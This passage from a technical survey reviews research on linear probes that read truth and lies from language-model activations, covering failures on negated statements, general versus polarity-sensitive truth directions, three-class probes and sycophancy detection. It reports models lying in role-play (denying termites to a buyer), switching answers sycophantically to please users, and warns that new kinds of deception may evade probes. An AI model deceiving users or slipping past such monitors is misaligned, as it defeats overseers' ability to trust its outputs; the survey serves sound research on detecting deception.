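Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this classifier for LLaMA-30B, which has 60 layers, and wrote negated versions of some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. About half of the negated statements are true. They trained one set of classifiers on ordinary statements from other topics, and a second set on all the ordinary statements plus negated ones from the topic they were not testing. The table gives accuracies in percent.

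| Topic | Layer | Ordinary statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| Facts | 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Facts | 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 52 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |
| Companies | 56 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Companies | 60 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

A classifier that detected no signal in the negated statements would score about 50%. A score of 37% means that the classifier detected a signal but tended to assign the opposite labels.

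Training on some negations helped less than one might expect. The second set of classifiers was also trained on the non-negated version of every test statement, which could have made them less accurate. A flexible network that learned to label "The earth orbits the sun" as true might also label "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true.

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues designed to work without labels, also failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on pairs of a statement and its negation. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In one run on the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for ordinary statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect "not". Normalization is supposed to prevent this, and it does stop a linear probe from separating the two groups so cleanly. However, this probe had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which could pick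 up differences that remain after normalization.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better training data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can train and test a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the remaining statements, many other properties coincide with truth. The probe might detect whether a sentence is true and contains no negation, is true and easy to verify online, or is commonly believed. Adding negated sentences rules out the first possibility. Ruling out the others would require true statements that few people believe or that are hard to verify, which researchers are most likely to label wrongly. If the labels contain popular errors, a probe for common belief could outscore a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's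 data, for example, includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true.

Another objection is that the probability a probe outputs may not be the model's own belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by learning to predict the opposite of whatever an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes. Similarly, training rewards a probe for matching the labels, whether or not the model uses the information as the probe does. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt the philosopher Harding's three conditions for an activation pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the first condition, while steering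 experiments like those on LLaMA-2 provide evidence about the second.

They do not conclude that language models lack beliefs. They think that tracking the truth could help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is largely an empirical question.

### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for the backwards scores. They model the activation of a statement as

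$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector $t_P$ is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

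Suppose $\mu = 0$, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. A mean-difference probe trained on the two affirmative statements below has the direction $(1, 2)$.

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | Activation | Score along $(1, 2)$ | Score along $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Egypt | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Egypt | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
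| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. More generally, its direction is proportional to $t_G + t_P$, and a true negated statement lies at $t_G - t_P$, so the score is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

The probe's performance on negated statements depends only on which vector is longer. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the two vectors are equally long, it performs at chance, and if $t_G$ is longer, it labels them correctly.

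In these examples, $\tau p$ is 1 whenever the city and country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". The second direction might therefore represent how closely two things are associated, as Marks and Tegmark suggested for smaller models.

### Fitting the two directions

Bürger and colleagues choose $t_G$ and $t_P$ to minimize the squared distance between the predicted and actual activations. With equal numbers of each kind of statement, the solution is simple. If $d_A$ is the mean true activation minus the mean false one for affirmative statements, and $d_N$ is the same for negated ones, then

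$$t_G = \tfrac14(d_A + d_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac14(d_A - d_N)$$

In the Paris example, $d_A = (2, 4)$ and $d_N = (2, -4)$, from which we recover $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The general truth direction is therefore a mass-mean direction computed from pooled data. This is why training on statements together with their opposites helps.

"Truth is Universal" fitted a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive direction to activations from layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, using six topics and holding out one at a time for testing. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction classified affirmative statements accurately, but its accuracy on negated ones was close to 0%. The paper reported the same two-direction structure in a Gemma model, LLaMA2-13B-chat and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

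A check for further directions used principal component analysis on the average true and average false activations in each dataset. With affirmative and negated statements together, two components explained more than 60% of the variance, and adding sentences with "and" or "or" did not produce a prominent third. However, a probe trained on activations with both directions removed could still separate true from false statements about cities, which suggests that some features track truth only within a topic.

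They then built a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It uses an activation's position along $t_G$, scaled up for longer statements, and its position along a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, so the cutoff can differ between the two. The table compares its accuracy in percent with that of logistic regression and contrast-consistent search.

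| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9 | 94.5 | 82.3 |
| Sentences with "and" or "or" | 75.1 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
| Lies in role-play scenarios | 95 | 79 | 73 |

Logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement was as accurate as TTPD on new topics, so most of the benefit there comes from the training data. TTPD's advantage is largest on lies, but the 95% figure covers only 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, out of 208 LLaMA3-8B replies that Bürger sorted by hand. In one scenario, the model played an estate agent who needed to sell a house with termites, and it told the buyer there were no bugs.

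Truth probes did worse in a larger test co-authored by Bürger, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). The test used 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes from earlier work failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

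### The balance changes with depth

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also took a probe trained on affirmative city statements and tested it on the negated ones.

In layers 4 to 10, the affirmative probe's AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity-sensitive direction's share was falling. The affirmative probe began to work on negated statements in the middle layers.

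The formula above predicts this sequence. If the two directions are roughly at right angles, their shares of the variance are proportional to their squared lengths. A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore swap true and false on negated statements at layer 7, perform near chance on them at layer 12, and classify them correctly in later layers. The formula is exact only for mean-difference probes, and Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, but the pattern is the same. Bürger and colleagues also found that true and false negated statements failed to separate along the affirmative direction at layer 12.

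Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. This limits the claim that the structure is universal, but it doesn't undermine the explanation of why probes fail on negated statements.

However, depth does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results. They probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where the general direction should dominate, and still got backwards scores. Their model was older, their classifier was nonlinear, and they used the activation at the last word instead of the full stop. Any of these differences could explain the result.

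### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether truth directions persist when checking a statement takes several steps, using six tasks about the locations of cities and three about arithmetic. For each task, the last column of the table gives the share of the total variance in layer 25 activations that lies along the direction of a probe trained on that task.

| Task | Example | Variance along the probe direction |
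|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| Two facts | A sentence stating both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
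| Two counts, six cities | A sentence stating that a list of six cities has exactly 2 in Germany and 1 in Greece. | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | 0.5% |

A probe can be accurate even when little of the variance lies along its direction. Probes separated correct one-operation sums from incorrect ones well, although their direction accounted for only 1% of the variance. Correct and incorrect sums overlapped much more when they had two or three operations.

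Probes trained on the two-city counting task had an AUROC of about 1.0 on new examples of that task, but 0.57 on the five-city task. A probe trained on the five-city task itself reached 0.82. When Poulis and colleagues tested lists of intermediate length, most of the drop came between two cities and three. With two cities, the model may not need to count, since it can check each fact separately, as it would for a sentence with "and".

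The 0.82 result shows that the activations contain some information about the correct count, so the two-city probe's failure on longer lists was not due to a complete lack of signal. But Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model could answer these questions itself. A probe cannot detect a result that the model has not computed, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not have computed a three-step sum by the time it processes the full stop. The harder statements are also longer, which could affect the probes in other ways.

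### Asking the model to judge

In the tests above, the model read each statement on its own. Poulis and colleagues also tried prompts that asked "Is the following correct?", followed by the statement and "Answer:". For simple city facts, the probes from these prompts were almost at right angles to the probes from the statements alone, whereas probes from differently worded instructions closely resembled one another.

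The instruction made some probes transfer better. At layer 25, it raised the average AUROC on the three simplest city tasks from 0.96 to 1.0 for a probe trained on one-operation sums. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly without the instruction but reached 0.96 with it. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor. The gains varied between model families. In the Gemma models, they appeared mainly for probes trained on counting.

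With control prompts that kept the question but left out "Answer:", the probes pointed in nearly the same direction as those trained without an instruction. When the prompt kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Green table running bright", the direction shifted less than with a real question, and transfer did not improve. The full effect therefore required both the question and the cue to answer. One possible reason is that the model computes a verdict when it is about to answer, and a probe at that position detects it. If so, the probe would be useful for checking answers but would reveal less about what the model represents when it isn't asked to judge.

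### Three assumptions about truth probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticize three assumptions behind most of these probes.

One objection to linear truth probes is that they place truth and falsehood at opposite ends of one axis, which forces them to call every statement true or false, even statements about things the model has never encountered. Another is that human labels are treated as a record of what the model knows. People can check that Bissau is not in Congo, but a model may have learned nothing about Bissau. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the uncertainty could come from either the model or the probe. The last objection is to the assumption that the truth signal is at the final token. In one example, a mean-difference probe correctly classified a statement as false at its full stop, but gave a confident "true"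 at the question mark of a follow-up question.

To test probes on a third category besides true and false, researchers wrote about 22,700 affirmative and negated statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and labelled each true, false or neither. The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program generated these names from letter patterns in real names, and the researchers removed any that turned out to exist.

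### Training on whole sentences

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), learns from the activations of all the tokens in a sentence. In multiple-instance learning, labels apply to groups of items, called bags. A bag is labeled positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise. Here each sentence is a bag, and its token activations are the items.

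Training a probe for "true" takes three steps:

1. Fit a support vector machine, which seeks the widest gap between two classes, to the bags. It looks for the tokens in true sentences that best distinguish them from other sentences.
2. Score every token in the true sentences. Relabel a token as positive if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia." in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." Relabel all other tokens as negative.
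3. Fit an ordinary support vector machine to the relabelled tokens.

In the second step, the researchers help the probe by marking which part of each training sentence completes the claim. At test time, the probe has to locate that part without the marks.

One method trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", then combines their scores into probabilities. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of plausible labels, using further labelled statements to determine how large the set must be. On similar data, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. If the set contains no label or more than one, the probe abstains. The guarantee only covers how often the set contains the human label, so it does not address Levinstein and Herrmann's objection that a probe's output may differ from what the model believes.

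### Results with three labels

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. They adapted three two-class probes, including the mean-difference probe and TTPD, to return "neither" whenever conformal prediction did not leave exactly one label. These probes often confidently labelled statements about invented places as true or false. A three-class support vector machine trained on the last token did much better, but sAwMIL outperformed it in 46 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset and transferred better to other datasets.

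The comparison with the two-class probes is uneven, because only the three-class probes saw "neither" statements in training. The comparison with the three-class support vector machine is fairer, and it favours using whole sentences. The "neither" probe may respond to unfamiliar words instead of a lack of evidence for the claim, because every "neither" statement contains invented names. The researchers acknowledge that these statements are stand-ins that need further validation.

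To test steering, they added each probe's direction to the activation just before the end of the claim and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct ending compared with a random ending. At the strongest setting, the standardized effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.411 for TTPD and 0.155 for the mean-difference probe. TTPD's general truth direction steered almost as well as sAwMIL's, although TTPD was much worse at sorting statements into three classes.

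Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that sAwMIL's "true" and "false" directions are far from opposite, and conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. But training with a third class can produce this result on its own. Suppose true statements lie at $(1, 0)$, false ones at $(-1, 0)$ and "neither" statements at $(0, 1)$. True and false are exact opposites, but the widest gap between true statements and the rest is along $(1, -1)$, and the widest gap between false statements and the rest is along $(-1, -1)$, at right angles to the first.

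## One truth direction or many

Probes trained on one kind of statement often fail on another, as with negation and counting. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, conclude from tests on ten datasets that models represent truth differently in each kind of task. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that this doesn't follow. They hypothesize that a model's activations contain many truth directions at once, including some that work for every kind of statement, some that work for a few kinds and some that work for only one. A probe trained on a single kind would then pick up a mixture of these directions and could fail on other kinds even though a general direction exists.

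### Five truth types and two kinds of lie

To test this, Ying and colleagues assembled true and false claims of five types.

| Type | Example of a true claim |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" describes acceptable conduct. |

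The ethical items come from an existing dataset. For the other four types, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then made each one false by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information, and the researchers filtered the results by hand. This leaves about 1,200 claims per type. Each claim appears as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact", so the model processes it as its own output. Because "not" appears more often in the false claims, a probe could partly separate true from false by detecting that word. The ethical items don't have this problem, because the reply is "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and either can be true.

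The sycophantic-lying set uses multiple-choice science questions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct first answered each question without a user biography, and that answer was taken as its belief. It then answered again with a prompt that included the biography of an expert user and the answer that user preferred. Suppose the model first chose A. If the user prefers D and the model now answers D, that counts as a lie. The matching honest example has the same question and biography, but the user prefers A and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user in both examples, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. The model switched on only 8.5% of questions, and less often when it had been confident at first.

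The label here marks honesty, because it depends on the model's earlier answer and not on the facts. The results were much the same when the researchers kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so the distinction made little difference in practice.

In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt instructs the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The statements are true and false sentences from Azaria and Mitchell. Ying and colleagues label the true ones as lies because they violate the user's expectation of falsehoods. A probe for literal truth should score close to 0 AUROC on this set, and a probe for whether the model does what the user expects should score close to 1.

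### Where the probes transfer

The researchers compared logistic regression, mean differences and linear discriminant analysis at several layers. They chose logistic regression at layer 33, trained on the average activation over the reply's tokens, because it transferred best among the five truth types. This choice favours transfer within those types, though it shouldn't much affect the contrast with lying.

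Every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of its own kind. Probes for the five types also transferred well to one another, with the definitional probe scoring 0.99 on empirical claims, for example. But these five probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional claims, and the expectation-inverted probe averaged about 0.28 on the five types, so it tended to rank false claims above true ones.

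One probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each one as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them.

However, the joint probe has to score true statements higher than false ones under ordinary prompts and lower under the dishonest-persona prompt, so it can't be tracking literal truth. A linear probe can do this only if some component of the activations reverses with the prompt, much as Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction reverses when a statement is negated. Such a direction may be better described as "fits what the prompt calls for" than as "true".

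### Why failed transfer leaves the question open

Suppose that true statements in domain A have the activation $(1, 1)$ and false ones $(-1, -1)$, while in domain B true statements have $(1, -1)$ and false ones $(-1, 1)$. With a little equal noise in both coordinates, a probe trained on A learns the direction $(1, 1)$ and one trained on B learns $(1, -1)$. These directions have a cosine of zero, and each probe performs at chance on the other domain. But the direction $(1, 0)$ separates true from false in both domains, and a probe trained on both together would find it. Two domains can therefore share a perfect truth direction even when probes trained on each separately are orthogonal and fail to transfer.

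The same example also shows a weakness in the argument from joint training. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the four points lie along two axes, one for each domain. The data are the same, but it is now natural to say that each domain has its own truth direction, and the "shared" direction is the sum of the two.

Sums like this can work for many domains. For example, ten domains might have truth directions that are all at right angles to each other. In this example, the averages for true and false statements in each domain are at 1 and −1 along that domain's direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. Along the sum of the ten directions, scaled to length 1, the averages in each domain are at about 0.32 and −0.32. This sum gives an AUROC of about 0.99 in every domain, even though no two domains share a truth direction.

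*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, from researchers at Apple, reports something close to this. For seven question-answering tasks, a probe trained on all of them performed about as well as adding up the weights of seven separate probes. The paper treats this as evidence that the directions are separate, but the example with $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ predicts the same result, so the result can't settle whether they are.

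Testing probes on a domain left out of training is more informative, because a direction that models use for truth in general should work there, whereas a sum of unrelated directions should perform at chance. The Apple researchers trained probes on six tasks and tested them on a seventh, and performance fell substantially whichever task they left out. Even when they used labels from the seventh task to find the best combination of the other six probes, the combination did worse than a probe trained on that task. A more complex classifier, which routed each activation to one of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe.

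### Training on over 40 datasets

Six training tasks may be too few. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on eight datasets from the other three: answering short questions, summarizing and completing passages. The hyperplane is the boundary, perpendicular to a probe's direction, that separates "correct" from "incorrect".

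They trained a probe on each attention head's activations at the last token, kept the one or two most accurate heads for each training dataset, and joined those heads' outputs into one long vector. A logistic probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on TruthfulQA and 54.4% on the eight test datasets. A probe trained on the varied data was much more accurate on the unseen tasks. The table compares this probe with two baselines: asking the model whether the answer is correct, and using the probability that the model assigns to the answer. All figures are percentages.

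| Model | Asking the model | Answer probability | Logistic probe | Mean-difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 64.8 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | 72.7 | 66.1 | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1 | 64.3 | 72.2 | 77.1 |

Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. This fits the idea that a probe trained on one dataset learns its quirks, and that training on varied datasets cancels them out.

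These results are better evidence for a shared direction than results from a joint probe tested on its own training domains, but 70% accuracy is far below the near-perfect scores that probes reach on simple statements. In the 13B model, the best probe was only about one percentage point more accurate than asking the model. Adding the test datasets to the training data raised the logistic probe's accuracy in the 7B model to 79.1%, so some of the signal that probes can read was specific to each dataset.

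The data may also contain a shared shortcut. The labels mark whether a supplied answer is correct. For many datasets, GPT models wrote the false answers while the true ones came from the original data, so a probe could generalize by detecting the style of machine-written text. This wouldn't explain the results on multiple-choice data, where the wrong options came with the dataset.

### Skill-specific error probes

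Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer is correct from the activation at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Most transfer scores were above 0.5. This could come from a common truth signal or from the model's confidence, which also helps predict whether an answer is correct and can be read from the output. Orgad and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of a baseline that uses only the lowest logit among the answer tokens. The probes rarely beat this baseline outside their own dataset. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as three sets of factual questions and three sets that test common sense, with probes transferring within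 each group. The researchers conclude that models have several "skill-specific" truth mechanisms instead of a universal one.

The subtraction is a good way to tell whether a transferred probe is more useful than the output alone, but it is less suited to deciding whether a shared direction exists. If a model represented confidence along one direction in every task, a probe could transfer perfectly and still gain nothing over the baseline. Each test also involved only a pair of datasets, so the tests couldn't find a direction that appears only when several datasets are pooled. Orgad and colleagues suggest training on more varied data to improve transfer.

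### Comparing probes by the scores they give

The low cosines between truth probes have been another argument for separate directions. Ying and colleagues object to the measure. Their activations have 8,192 coordinates, but nearly all of the variation lies in fewer than 100 dimensions. Logistic regression can put weight on the remaining dimensions with almost no effect on its predictions, and ordinary cosine counts that weight in full. They use a covariance-weighted version instead, known as Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

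$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the weights of two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, with true and false examples pooled. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Suppose the test activations have three uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4, 0.01 and 0.01, and take the probes $u = (1, 2, 0)$ and $v = (1, 0, 2)$. Their ordinary cosine is $1/5 = 0.2$, which suggests that they have little in common. The weighted cosine is

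$$\frac{4}{4 + 0.04} \approx 0.99$$

because the second and third coordinates hardly vary, so both scores depend almost entirely on the first. Disagreement in the opposite direction is possible too. The probes $(1, 5, 0)$ and $(-1, 5, 0)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0.92 and a weighted cosine of −0.88, so they would rank most pairs of test examples in opposite orders.

For each pair of domains, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the two domains' probes, weighted by the covariance of the domain where they tested transfer. In a linear fit, these weighted cosines explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosines. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* had found a correlation of only 0.59 between ordinary cosine and transfer, and its probes may appear nearly orthogonal partly because ordinary cosine ignores covariance.

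Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the fit is so close. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes in the new domain, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in each class are Gaussian and the classes are balanced, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}$$

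where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula for the cosine assumes that the other probe separates the new domain almost perfectly. At $s = 1$ the AUROC is 0.76 and the weighted cosine 0.45, and at $s = 2$ they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The relationship held in three models and on 24 datasets, including ones about gender and general language tasks, with an $R^2$ above 0.93 in every case. It weakened to 0.79 with mean-difference probes.

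This makes the 0.98 less informative about truth than it first appears. If a probe's scores correlate strongly with those of a probe that already classifies the new domain well, it will classify that domain well too, whatever concept they detect. Calculating the weighted cosine also requires labelled data from the new domain, and anyone who has that data can measure transfer directly. The measure is still useful because it shows that probes with a low ordinary cosine don't necessarily detect different things.

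### Removing general directions to find specific ones

Training a probe on all domains may find a general truth direction, but training on one domain doesn't necessarily find a direction specific to it, because general directions work there too. Ying and colleagues separate general from domain-specific directions by erasing directions in two stages, using the repeated projection that Elazar and colleagues had used to remove grammatical information from BERT's representations.

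1. Apply it to probes trained on all domains together, and record each direction removed.
2. With those general directions gone, apply it to each domain separately, again recording the directions.

Between the two stages, they also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional claims. Otherwise, the directions meant to be specific to one domain would still have worked on related domains.

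The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test about insider trading, and the next few also worked across domains. The directions from the second stage were accurate in their own domain and mostly near chance elsewhere. Each dataset therefore contains label information that the general directions miss, but this information may not be about truth, because a writing quirk in one dataset would also predict that dataset's labels and fail on others.

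To look for directions between these extremes, the researchers erased one truth type at a time with LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a label, and then trained new probes on the other types. These probes remained accurate on their own type, so they didn't need the erased directions. But they now transferred to some types and failed on others, depending on both the erased type and the training type. A single shared direction can't produce this pattern. The researchers summarized it by fitting a model that divides the activation space into parts shared by different sets of domains. The largest parts were shared by three to six domains. The parts' exact sizes depend on the assumption that each shared part adds to a probe's AUROC, which is only a rough approximation.

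### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues repeated the removal procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added the resulting directions to the output of the MLP in layer 15. They tested the effect on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA by comparing the log-probability of each correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

Specific directions increased the gap in favour of the correct answer by an average of 0.05, which raises the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5%. The general direction reduced the gap by 0.07, which lowers that ratio by about 7%. The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it initially favoured the wrong one. The helpful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less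 probable. The general direction increased the probability of both answers, but more for the wrong one.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a combination of specific ones and that only the specific ones influence the model's output. If so, the general direction could be useful for monitoring but not for control. However, the test favours the specific directions, because most of them came from factual data and the test questions were factual, while the general direction also had to fit sycophancy. The specific sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. All the directions were also probe weights, which steered less well than mean differences in experiments by Marks and Tegmark and by Li and colleagues. A general direction computed from mean differences might do better.

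### Sycophancy in base and chat models

Post-training turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues asked whether it could be responsible for the poor transfer to sycophantic lying. They trained probes on every truth type except the ethical one and tested them on sycophancy. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, for the chat versions. They suggest that post-training moves the model's representation of sycophancy away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

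The drop in transfer is clear in the Llama models, but in the Qwen models it appeared only when the probe had a much stronger penalty on large weights. The link between geometry and behaviour is more doubtful, because a model's sycophancy can change a great deal without a matching change in geometry. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) used training to reduce sycophancy by 93% in one model and 46% in another, but transfer between sycophancy and factual probes changed by less than 0.05 AUROC.

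Pandey also argues that looking only at directions can hide what two tasks share. Across twelve models, the attention heads that responded most to false statements had a median overlap of 67% with those that responded most to a user's false belief. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. In a Gemma model, mean-difference probes restricted to the part of activation space shared by the two tasks transferred between them with an AUROC of 0.83.

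This result conflicts less with the 0.55 from Ying and colleagues than it seems to, because the two studies used different labels. Pandey compared prompts in which the user's stated belief was wrong with prompts in which it was right, and read the activation before the model replied, so the label is close to whether a statement in the prompt is true. Ying and colleagues labeled whether the model's reply departed from its own earlier answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) used a label closer to that of Ying and colleagues, based on whether a model abandons a correct answer after the user expresses doubt. The resulting direction had limited overlap with earlier truth directions.

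Even within sycophancy, how much different kinds share a representation varies by model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for sycophancy about facts and about opinions. Applying the factual probe to sycophancy about opinions lowered AUROC by 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B and by 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B.

### What counts as a truth direction

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards. Ying and colleagues count any direction along which the labels separate as a truth direction, whether or not the model uses it. They call it general if the labels separate along it in all their domains. General directions clearly exist by that standard, but the sum of ten unrelated directions would also qualify. Liu and colleagues require a direction to work on tasks absent from its training data, which is harder to satisfy by accident, and they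 leave causal tests to future work. Orgad and colleagues require a universal signal to transfer and to be more informative than the model's output confidence.

A combination of separate directions is good enough for monitoring the kinds of lie in its training data, but only a direction that reflects something common to all lies would be expected to catch a new kind. Sycophancy is the clearest test so far. Probes trained on factual truth detected it poorly even in base models, and Ying and colleagues conclude that robust detection still requires sycophantic examples in the training data. They recommend training on data as varied as possible, but warn that new types of deception may still evade the probe.

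## Whether answer-correctness probes reveal hidden knowledge

When a probe judges answers more accurately than the model's own output does, researchers often conclude that the model has knowledge its output doesn't express. Orgad and colleagues state a version of this conclusion in their title, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) makes a similar claim about economic statistics, where a linear model fitted to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often gave better estimates than the language model's text output. But a probe learns from labelled examples, while the language model usually generates its output without any. The probe's higher score may come from unexpressed knowledge, from those labels, or from properties of the question that any other model could detect.

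### Knowledge as the ability to rank answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make the most careful case for hidden knowledge, starting with a definition. Take any rule $S$ that uses the model to score an answer to a question $q$. The model's knowledge according to that rule is the share of answer pairs that the rule puts in the right order:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

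Here $\Omega$ contains every pairing of a correct answer $a$ with a plausible incorrect one $\tilde a$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. An external rule uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal rule can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal rule gives a higher average $K$ than every external rule, by more than chance would explain.

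One of the study's questions to Gemma-2-9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. In the table, P(True) is the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
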